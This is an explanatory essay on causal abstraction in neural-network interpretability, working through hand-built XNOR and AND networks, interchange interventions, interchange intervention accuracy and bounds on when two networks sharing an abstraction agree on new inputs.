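# Do Two Models That Share a High-Level Causal Abstraction Generalize Alike?

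## Causal models, interventions and what it means to abstract a network

Causal abstraction is a relation between two models of the same system, a detailed one and a simpler one that leaves out most of the detail but still gets the causes and effects right. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to give a precise meaning to claims like "this network runs that algorithm". People who make such a claim usually want it to predict what the network will do on new inputs, as well as explain the cases they have already examined. If two networks fit the same simple model, will they also give the same answers on inputs that nobody has tried?

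The same question comes up with children. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a puzzle in which a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. A child who does well may have learned to compare the first two things, then the last two, and then the two results. A child who has learned this procedure should still cope when up and down arrows replace the faces. Another child might score just as well with a method that depends on something particular to the faces. Both children fit the procedure on every puzzle with faces, and the difference appears only with the arrows.

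### Causal models and interventions

In the version that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out for neural networks, a causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and each mechanism is a deterministic function that fixes one variable's value from the values of others. No variable in the models discussed here depends on itself through a loop, so running a model means starting from the inputs and computing forward.

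The children's procedure defines a small causal model with four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 if they differ, an operation called XNOR. $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the output $C$ does the same for $B_1$ and $B_2$. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$ and $C = 0$.

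An intervention changes a model from outside. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, if we keep the input at (1, 0, 1, 1) but fix $B_2$ at 0, then $B_2$ no longer depends on $A_3$ and $A_4$. $C$ still follows its old mechanism, and because both of its inputs are now 0, its value is 1. Feeding in an input is also an intervention by this definition, because it fixes the input variables.

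A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, the numbers that each unit passes on, and each activation is typically computed by taking a weighted sum of earlier ones and applying a fixed nonlinear function. Networks are much easier to experiment on than brains or economies because a researcher can read and overwrite any activation exactly. All the arithmetic is visible, but researchers lack a description of it that is short enough to understand. The network in full detail is the low-level model, and the short algorithm that someone proposes to describe it is the high-level model.

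### Translating between the two levels

Comparing a network with a high-level causal model requires an alignment map, which translates activations into high-level variables. The map first sorts the low-level variables into one group for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the high-level model leaves out. Then, for each group except the leftover one, it gives a rule that turns the group's activations into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. The rule can be partial, meaning that some patterns of activation have no translation.

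Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, supplied the condition that a translation has to meet, and they called the simpler model an exact transformation of the detailed one when it does. Write $L$ for the low-level model and $H$ for the high-level model, $\tau$ for the translation of states and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions. Leaving out probabilities, the condition is

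$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every low-level intervention $i$ that has a translation, where $L_i$ is the low-level model after that intervention. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, performs it on the algorithm and runs that. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes up from the same low-level intervention that must end at the same place.

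Temperature is the standard example of a successful abstraction. A physicist who wants to know what heating does to a gas can track every molecule and average at the end, or reason about temperature and pressure from the start, and get the same answer. Rubenstein and colleagues use total cholesterol as a cautionary example of a failed abstraction. It is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite results, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Medical researchers once treated the total as a cause of heart disease and ran trials with diets that raised or lowered it, and different trials reached opposite conclusions. A better equation linking the total to heart disease would not have helped, because the mistake was grouping LDL and HDL into one variable.

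The condition alone is still too loose, because it lets the modeler choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern show this with two small models, a first in which $X_2$ copies $X_1$ and a second in which the two variables are unrelated. If the first model allows only interventions on $X_1$, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, then each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ only in the first.

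Their remedy was to let the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. In the strictest version, which they named constructive abstraction, each high-level variable also gets its own separate group of low-level variables, as in the alignment map above. (The idea of grouping variables goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961.) An intervention therefore counts only if it sets every variable in each group it touches. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three blocs of 33, with a high-level model that records only each bloc's total. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc sets its total, but setting one person's vote does not correspond to any particular change at the high level, so the condition does not cover it.

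### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network that the XNOR circuit abstracts. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, thirteen variables in all. Every hidden unit and the output apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - X_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_2 - X_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_3 - X_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_4 - X_3).$$

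At most one unit in each pair is above zero, so $p = h_1 + h_2$ is the size of the gap between the first two inputs, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ is the gap between the last two. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output weights these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q).$$

(The paper prints the last two weights without minus signs. The circuit fits only with them, and the formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* includes them.)

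The alignment map matches each $X_i$ to $A_i$ with its value unchanged. It matches the pair $h_1, h_2$ to $B_1$, which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise, and matches $h_3, h_4$ to $B_2$ by the same rule. It matches $Y$ to $C$, which is 1 if $Y$ is 0 and 0 if $Y$ is positive. It puts the second hidden layer in the leftover group.

In an ordinary run on (1, 0, 1, 1), the first layer gives 1, 0, 0, 0, so $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. The second layer gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. That is positive, so $C = 0$, which is what the circuit gave.

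But a match on the output shows little about what happens inside the network. Researchers test that with the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, in which they run the network on one input, the base, while setting some activations to the values they take on another input, the source. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two. To test it, the network is run on (1, 2, 3), but with that location's contents replaced by those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and 15 would suggest that the location holds the sum of all three numbers.

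They overwrite activations rather than just read them because a classifier trained on activations can recover a quantity that the network never uses. In the same paper, they applied the method to a real language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A network built on the language model BERT, which got 88% of a hard test set right, partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm, while a weaker network that got 46% right showed no such structure.

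In the XNOR network, the base is again (1, 0, 1, 1), the source is (0, 0, 1, 0), and we swap in $h_3$ and $h_4$, which are 1 and 0 on the source. The patched network then has $p = 1$ from the base and $q = 1$ from the source. The sum going into the output is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so $C = 1$. In the circuit, the same swap sets $B_2$ to 0, its value on the source. $B_1$ is already 0, so $C$ is also 1.

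| Run | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | Second layer | $Y$ | $C$ from the network | $C$ from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with $h_3, h_4$ from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs give 0, but the mixture gives 1. A network that only carried its final answer forward through $h_3$ and $h_4$ could not produce this result.

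One successful swap does not prove an exact abstraction, but the full check is short here. The output depends on the first hidden layer only through $p$ and $q$, which are each 0 or 1 when the inputs are 0s and 1s. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, $Y$ is 0; otherwise it is 0.01. These cases cover all sixteen inputs and every possible swap between them.

Trained networks are rarely this neat. When researchers trained a network on a version of the same task, they found no grouping of individual units that matched the circuit's variables. The variables appeared only after they rotated the coordinate axes of a hidden layer. Researchers disagree about how much of this recoding an alignment map should be allowed to do.

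### Behavioral tests and new inputs

Ordinary testing, where someone supplies inputs and looks only at the outputs, is the weakest case of the same framework. *Causal Abstraction* treats a system's behavior as a two-variable chain from input to output, so the only interventions to check are choices of input. A lookup table of sixteen answers fits that chain as well as the thirteen-variable network does, and so would any other device that gets the sixteen cases right. Two systems are in plain agreement when their outputs match and nobody has intervened on their internal variables.

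Interchange interventions test more than ordinary accuracy only when the base and source inputs differ. If they are the same, the swap overwrites each activation with the value it already had, so interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps that produce the right output) equals ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, the test is harder and can rule out some ways of getting the right answers, though not necessarily the ones that would fail on new inputs.

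An abstraction's tested domain is the set of inputs on which someone has checked it. For the XNOR network, these are the sixteen combinations of 0 and 1. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the inputs used to train the network or test the abstraction, and off-distribution otherwise. An in-distribution input can still be new. A puzzle with familiar shapes and faces is in-distribution for the child even if nobody has posed that exact puzzle before, while the arrows are off-distribution.

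The network accepts any real numbers, so it can be tested off-distribution, for example on (200, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the circuit's rule gives 1. But the gaps are 200 and 1, and the network's output is 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to 0. Strictly speaking, this does not refute the abstraction, because the alignment map covers only inputs of 0 and 1. A similar limit applies inside the network. As Geiger and colleagues point out, constructive abstraction concerns only the hidden values that actual inputs produce.

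When the values in both pairs differ, this network departs from the circuit's rule once one gap is more than 199 times the other. A second network is identical except that both −0.99 weights are replaced by −0.5. On inputs of 0 and 1, its $Y$ is still 0 when the gaps are equal and still positive (now 0.5) when they are not, so the same circuit abstracts it exactly under the same alignment map. But the second network departs from the rule once one gap is more than 3 times the other. The two networks match on all sixteen inputs of 0s and 1s and on every swap, but on the input (4, 0, 1, 0) the first network's output translates to 1 and the second's to 0.

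## When a shared exact abstraction guarantees the same behavior

The two hand-built networks give different outputs on (4, 0, 1, 0) because the circuit abstracts them only on inputs of 0 and 1. If the circuit abstracted both networks on every input they accept, their translated outputs would have to match on all of those inputs.

### The proof

The argument is easiest to follow if inputs are kept apart from other interventions. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the condition for an exact abstraction this way, with a separate map $\delta$ that translates inputs. For a network $N$ and a high-level model $H$, it is

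$$\tau(N_i(b)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\delta(b))$$

for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$ that has a translation.

Suppose that two networks both satisfy this condition with the same $H$. Their hidden layers may have nothing in common, so each network can have its own rules for translating hidden activations. But they share the input map $\delta$ and an output map $\pi$, the part of $\tau$ that translates outputs. Write $y_1(b)$ and $y_2(b)$ for the two networks' outputs on $b$, and $h(a)$ for the high-level model's output on $a$. Now let $i$ be the intervention that changes nothing, and ignore everything except the output. The condition becomes

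$$\pi(y_1(b)) = h(\delta(b)) = \pi(y_2(b))$$

for every $b$, so the two networks are in plain agreement once someone has translated their outputs. That is the whole proof.

The proof doesn't use the hidden layers, so a lookup table with the right answers could replace $H$. The proof also needs only an exact transformation that covers every input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes exact transformation as perhaps the weakest notion of abstraction in the literature. The intermediate variables matter when someone intervenes on them. If a swap in the first network and a swap in the second translate to the same high-level intervention, the same algebra shows that the patched networks agree too.

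This guarantee is useful when someone can establish exactness without running every input, usually by algebra. Anyone who has already run both networks on every input could just compare the outputs. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network for positive numbers that adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, then halves the total. The first two terms add up to the gap between the numbers and the third is their sum, so half the total is the larger number. Another network could add $x_2$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which also gives the larger number. The one-step model "return the larger input" abstracts both networks, so they agree on every pair of positive numbers, including the infinitely many pairs nobody has run. The algebra for the first network doesn't hold for negative numbers, because ReLU turns their negative sum into 0. On (−1, −2),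 the first network gives 0.5 and the second gives −1.

### What happens without each condition

The proof requires that the abstraction be exact for both networks and cover every input, and that the networks share an input map and an output map.

Two networks can disagree if they follow the same abstraction only approximately. Suppose one network follows the XNOR circuit except on (0, 0, 0, 0), and another follows it except on (1, 1, 1, 1). Each gives the circuit's answer on fifteen of the sixteen inputs, and they disagree with each other on two. How much disagreement a given amount of error allows is a question for approximate abstraction. Networks can also agree without an exact abstraction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes a network that answers every input correctly but gives the wrong output after a swap,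 so the proposed algorithm does not abstract it under the proposed alignment map. The network still agrees with every other network that answers every input correctly.

The guarantee requires both networks to have the same input map. Suppose one network outputs its single input bit $x$ and another outputs $1 - x$. A high-level model that copies its input abstracts the first network if the map leaves the input bit unchanged, and it abstracts the second if the map flips the bit. The networks disagree on both inputs. The proof still shows that they agree on corresponding inputs, meaning inputs that the two maps translate to the same high-level value. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, each input is a shape represented by a pair of random numbers. Two networks with different numbers for "triangle" could share an exact abstraction and agree whenever each receives its own triangle,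 but this would not determine what either network does with the other's triangle.

The same two networks can share an abstraction but behave differently when their output maps differ. If the input bit stays unchanged for both networks but the output map flips the second network's output, the copying model again abstracts both. Their actual outputs then differ on every input, even though their translated outputs match.

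Two models that share an output map can still differ in any output detail that the map discards. The shapes network has two output units, one for "true" and one for "false", and its output map keeps only which of the two is larger. Scores of 0.1 and 0 count as "true", and so do scores of 10 and 0. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "true" about 52% in the first case and more than 99.99% in the second. With a language model, the map might record only whether the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) is "True" or "False". GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about fifty thousand other tokens, and their probabilities could differ between two models that share the abstraction. If a program samples from those probabilities, the two models can write different text even on inputs that the abstraction covers.

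A finer output map gives a stronger guarantee, and a map that merges no two outputs guarantees that the models' outputs are identical. But the high-level model would then have to reproduce every score exactly, which is hard for a short algorithm.

Full coverage is the condition that researchers are least likely to meet with a trained network, partly because alignment maps can be partial, which Beckers and Halpern did not allow. In the shapes example, the network accepts any eight real numbers, but the input map translates only three pairs of numbers, one for each shape. Each input has four shapes, so the abstraction covers only 81 inputs. Checking every swap requires 6,561 combinations of inputs for swaps of one variable and 531,441 for swaps of two. Geiger and colleagues' code confirms that the abstraction is exact, but only for combinations of those 81 inputs.

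Coverage also trades off against exactness. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then tested which sums each layer represented. In the middle layers, hypotheses about partial sums were only partly accurate, and they concluded that the network represented different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms, each describing the network on some of the inputs. The combined description became less accurate as it covered more inputs. Two networks may therefore fit the same algorithm exactly, but on different sets of inputs. The guarantee then covers only the inputs in both sets.

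### Two networks that copy different inputs

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a very small network to show what limited input coverage can miss. The network has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1. A hidden unit copies $X_1$, and the output copies the hidden unit, so $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The post considers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

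The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The alignment map matches $Y_3$ to the output and $Y_2$ to the hidden unit, but it matches $Y_1$ to $X_2$, the input that has no effect. The chain still passes every test, because $X_2$ equals $X_1$ in ordinary runs and overwriting the hidden unit changes the output just as overwriting $Y_2$ changes $Y_3$.

Now take a second network, identical except that its hidden unit copies $X_2$. It passes the same tests under the same maps.

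| Input | Hidden unit | Chain's output | Network that copies $X_1$ | Network that copies $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | left alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| either of these | set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either of these | set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | left alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows include every possible swap, because the hidden unit is 0 on one input and 1 on the other. The networks differ only in the last row, which is outside the tested domain. If the map matched $Y_1$ to $X_1$ instead, the first four rows would be the same, but on (1, 0) the chain would be wrong about the second network rather than the first.

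Something similar to the case of two inputs that always match happens in trained networks. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a fact about whether two tokens in the input match. The model got 99.7% of test cases right. When they searched for places in the model that held the final answer, one candidate in layer 7 had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%, well above chance but far from exact.

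To find out where it worked, they linked two inputs whenever swaps between them gave the right result in both directions, then looked for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. For most inputs in the group they found, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false. The formula then reduces to $o_3$, so swaps can't distinguish a feature that tracks only $o_3$ from one that holds the final answer. A researcher who tested only that group would have reported a nearly perfect abstraction. But the two features can differ when $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true, because the answer is then "true" whatever $o_3$ is.

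### Breaking any tested abstraction on one new input

The copying example depends on a coincidence between two inputs. A construction in the comments on the post does not. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and someone has verified an abstraction on 1 to $n$. Build a new network that is the same except for its output mechanism:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{the original mechanism's value} & \text{if the input is at most } n \\ x & \text{if the input is } n+1 \text{ or more.} \end{cases}$$

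$x$ can be any value that the output map does not translate to the high-level model's answer on $n+1$. Such a value always exists unless the output map merges all outputs into one. On the tested inputs, the new network behaves exactly like the old one, even when someone overwrites its hidden variables, so the abstraction still holds there, but it fails on $n+1$. Testing $n+1$ as well would not help much, because the same construction works for $n+2$.

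In a neural network, a single extra unit can be enough to do this. For example, we can give the hand-built XNOR network a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - 1)$, connect it to the output with a weight of −5 and put it in the leftover group. When $X_1$ is 0 or 1, the unit is 0, so all sixteen runs and every swap give the same results as before. On (2, 0, 0, 0), the original network outputs 0.02, which translates to 0, as the circuit's rule requires. In the altered network, the new unit subtracts 5, ReLU turns the result into 0, and that translates to 1.

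So an exact abstraction on a tested domain implies nothing about inputs outside that domain. Predicting behavior on a new input requires a further assumption, for example that training is unlikely to produce a unit like this one.

### Induction or misdescription?

The post's author objected that the abstraction gets the mechanism wrong even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), because it makes $X_2$ the cause of the output when the cause is $X_1$. This objection is different from the ordinary problem of induction, that no number of observed cases proves anything about the next one. The commenter who first proposed a construction of this kind had asked whether causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. The author agreed that they do and was not surprised, since there was never much reason to expect causal abstraction to guarantee generalization.

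A reader of the post defended explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all typical inputs but fail on ones designed to fool them, and the typical case is still worth explaining. The reader thought such an explanation should state its condition, here $x_1 = x_2$. Li and colleagues' method does something similar. They trained two classifiers to predict whether an unseen input would fall inside the group where the abstraction worked. One used the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, and the other used features of the network's activations. Both succeeded, and their predictions mostly agreed. The post's author replied to the reader that adding the condition makes the chain's predictions correct but does not make the chain a good account of how the network computes its output.

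The argument has some merit, because this case differs from ordinary induction. A researcher can read the network's weights and see that nothing leads from $X_2$ to the output, whereas nobody can inspect tomorrow's sunrise today. Changing $X_2$ alone would show the same thing, but that experiment is ruled out, only because it amounts to running the network on (0, 1) or (1, 0).

Still, the complaint works against exact transformation, but not so easily against constructive abstraction. If $Y_1$'s group contains only $X_2$, then setting $X_2$ to 1 while $X_1$ stays at 0 counts as an intervention on $Y_1$, and the network that copies $X_1$ fails the test. The modeler could avoid this failure by putting both inputs in $Y_1$'s group and translating only (0, 0) and (1, 1), much as a footnote in the post suggests. But then the abstraction no longer identifies $X_2$ alone as the cause, so it is harder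 to call it a misdescription. The problem for prediction remains, because the two copying networks share an exact abstraction but differ on (1, 0).

Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take a position between the two sides. They find it hard to see what more than a causal abstraction anyone could demand to explain one system's behavior on a fixed set of inputs. But researchers almost never aim for something that narrow. If a child who did well with faces failed with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child's $B_2$ represented sameness only within some limited domain, if at all.

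They raise the same worry about distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the part of a layer that plays the role of a high-level variable. That part may play the role only on the inputs used in the search, and a more powerful search method can overfit to those inputs more easily. To predict behavior on new inputs, they therefore want a map that not only passes the tests but also picks out parts of the network that are "native to how the system works", so that the network can apply the same algorithm to unfamiliar inputs.

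## Approximate abstraction and what interchange intervention accuracy measures

Trained networks rarely match a short algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report how close the match is. The most common measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps whose output matches the high-level model's prediction. If two networks both have an IIA of 98% for the same algorithm, that doesn't guarantee that they give the same answer on at least 96% of ordinary inputs, because IIA mostly measures a network's outputs after a swap rather than its outputs when it runs unmodified.

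### An average over pairs of inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA for one high-level variable at a time. With $n$ inputs, each can serve as the base or as the source, which gives $n^2$ ordered pairs. IIA is the average over all of them:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(L_{b\leftarrow s}) = H_{b\leftarrow s}\big]$$

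Here $L_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a researcher overwrites the activations matched to the variable with their values on source $s$. $H_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the high-level model's output after the same swap, and $\pi$ is the output map. The bracket is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

A thousand inputs give a million pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample. The later definition by Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction* replaces the equal weights with any probability distribution over swaps that the researcher chooses. An IIA score therefore depends on the network, the algorithm, the alignment map and the choice of swaps. A separate problem is that a flexible enough map can raise the score by itself. As *PLOT* (2026) notes, a high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested, but it does not establish an exact abstraction.

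### Every answer right, with an IIA of 81.25%

Geiger, Wu and their coauthors give a small network that computes AND, so its output should be 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the high-level model, one intermediate variable holds the first input, another holds the second, and the output is 1 if both variables are 1. The network has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

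and it answers 1 if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero. The alignment map matches $h_1$ to the first variable and $h_2$ to the second.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All four outputs are correct. We then run the network on (0, 1), but with $h_1$ taken from a run on (1, 0). In the high-level model, this swap sets the first variable to 1, and the second is already 1, so the output should be 1. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs 0.

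The swap fails because each hidden unit also carries a little of the other input. On (1, 1), this adds 0.05 to each unit, and the network's output is above zero only with both additions. A swap should produce a 1 whenever $h_1$ comes from an input that starts with 1 and $h_2$ comes from an input that ends with 1. In those cases $h_1$ is 0.5 or 0.45 and $h_2$ is 0.55 or 0.5, but only 0.5 and 0.55 add up to more than 1, so three of the four combinations fail. Each variable therefore has three failures among its 16 pairs, which leaves 26 successes out of 32, or 81.25%.

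None of the six failures can affect an ordinary run, because no input produces those combinations of hidden values. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one of the failed swaps, adjusting its weights to move its output toward the high-level model's answer. After one update, the IIA was 100% and the four ordinary answers had not changed. The original and updated networks agree on the whole tested domain, but the AND model abstracts only the updated one under this alignment map.

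The score also depends on how researchers count failures. Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable. The six failures occur in six different pairs, so by that rule the original network scores 10 out of 16, or 62.5%.

### A high IIA with wrong answers

The gap can also be in the opposite direction. With $n$ inputs and one variable, there are $n^2$ pairs of base and source inputs, and only the $n$ pairs that use the same input for both are equivalent to ordinary runs. With 1,000 inputs, these are 0.1% of all pairs.

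Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs fail, so that the IIA is $1 - \varepsilon$, and that the network gives the wrong plain answer on a share $e$ of the inputs. The $en$ wrong plain answers are all among the $\varepsilon n^2$ failed pairs, so

$$e \le n\varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 inputs, a model can have an IIA of 99.95% and still get half of them wrong, or an IIA of 99.9% and get all of them wrong.

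One can build a network that reaches this limit. A hidden layer records which input the network received, and the output mechanism reads both this record and the input itself. If the two differ, the record must have been swapped, and the mechanism gives the answer the high-level model predicts. If they match, it gives a wrong answer. On 1,000 inputs, this network gets every ordinary run wrong but has an IIA of 99.9%.

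Training is unlikely to produce anything like this, and researchers mostly study networks that already do the task well. But because it is possible, they have to measure plain accuracy separately rather than infer it from IIA.

### Average error and worst-case error

IIA is an average, so it can be high even if a few swaps go badly wrong. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, look at the worst case instead. Their running example is a climate model in which wind patterns over the Pacific affect sea temperatures, with a much simpler model on top that predicts El Niño, a recurring warming of the ocean surface. Beckers and colleagues measure how far the result of intervening and then translating is from the result of translating and then intervening. They take the largest distance over all interventions $i$ and all background conditions $u$:

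$$d(L, H) = \max_{i,\,u}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(\tau(L_i(u)),\ H_{\omega(i)}(\delta(u))\big)$$

Here $\delta$ translates the background conditions and is chosen to make the maximum as small as possible. The high-level model is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if $d(L, H)$ is at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0, the abstraction is exact.

An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows how worst-case error can differ from average error. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, and the translation rounds down to a multiple of ten. For 7 and 5, adding first gives 12, which rounds to 10, but rounding first gives 0 + 0 = 0. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 0 otherwise. The average error over all 100 pairs is therefore 4.5, while the worst-case error is 10.

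When each swap is scored only as right or wrong, the worst-case error is not very informative, since a single failed swap maximizes it. Beckers and colleagues also define softer versions. One averages over background conditions but keeps the worst intervention, and another gives the probability that the error reaches a certain size. They also allow an average over the different ways of carrying out one high-level intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not normally do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and Beckers and colleagues point out that leaving out such rare cases is often the whole purpose of an abstraction. This makes sense for a thermostat but is riskier when the goal is to predict behavior off-distribution, where those cases may be common.

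When outputs are numbers, the worst-case errors of two networks limit how far apart their translated outputs can be. If one network's translated output is always within $\alpha_1$ of the high-level model's output and the other's is always within $\alpha_2$, then the two translated outputs are within $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ of each other on every input that the abstraction covers. Average error doesn't give this guarantee for any particular input.

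### How often two networks can disagree

For answers that are simply right or wrong, a similar argument applies to shares of inputs. Suppose that two networks share an input map and an output map, and that inputs come from a distribution $P$. The first network's plain output differs from the high-level model's on a share $e_1$ of inputs, and the second network's differs on a share $e_2$. Wherever neither differs, both give the high-level model's answer, so they agree with each other. They can disagree only where at least one of them departs from the model, which gives

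$$P(\text{disagree}) \le e_1 + e_2.$$

If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both 0.02, the networks disagree on at most 4% of inputs. If they make the same mistakes, they don't disagree at all. If there are only two possible answers and the mistakes are statistically independent, they disagree on 3.92% of inputs, which is close to the bound. The bound doesn't depend on IIA, because $e_1$ and $e_2$ are error rates for behavior without interventions.

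Now suppose that the inputs come from a new distribution $Q$, which gives no input more than $r$ times the weight it had under $P$. The networks have not changed, so they still disagree on the same set of inputs, $D$. But $Q$ may weight each of those inputs up to $r$ times as heavily:

$$Q(\text{disagree}) = \sum_{x \in D} Q(x) \le r\sum_{x \in D} P(x) \le r(e_1 + e_2).$$

With $r = 5$, the 4% becomes 20%. For example, two networks might disagree only on questions with a double negative. If those are 4% of the test questions but 20% of users' questions, the networks will disagree on 20% of users' questions.

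Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift and $Q(x)/P(x)$ the density ratio. The sum above is a case of an identity that *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits to Shimodaira: the average loss under the new distribution equals the average under the old one when each input's loss is multiplied by its density ratio. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that it is known exactly. Even when a limit exists, it can be too high to help, since with errors of 2% each, the bound reaches 100% at $r = 25$.

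If $Q$ includes an input that $P$ never produced, no value of $r$ is large enough, because any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose a share $u$ of the inputs from $Q$ are of this kind and $r$ applies to the rest. Then the networks may disagree on up to $u + r(e_1 + e_2)$ of the inputs from $Q$. With $u = 0.1$ and the other numbers as before, that is 30%. If $P$ produced none of the inputs, as when arrows replace every face in the children's puzzle, the bound is 100%.

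### When errors do not add up

Adding the two errors works because the share of inputs on which two systems differ obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common way to compare probability distributions such as those that language models output, does not obey this inequality.

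Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, use a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature to illustrate the problem. They simplify the model in two steps, deleting the effect of one air conditioner and then the other. With both machines at their top setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two steps combined, which is more than twice the sum of 0.61. The original model puts the temperature above its lowest value 39% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the final model. They also prove that the divergence of each step can be arbitrarily small while the total is arbitrarily large.

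Two networks can each have a small divergence from the high-level model even when one has a large divergence from the other. Suppose the high-level model gives some word a probability of 0.5%, the first network gives it 1%, and the second gives it 0. Each network's divergence from the high-level model is below 0.01. But the first network's divergence from the second is infinite, because the second gives zero probability to a word that the first sometimes produces.

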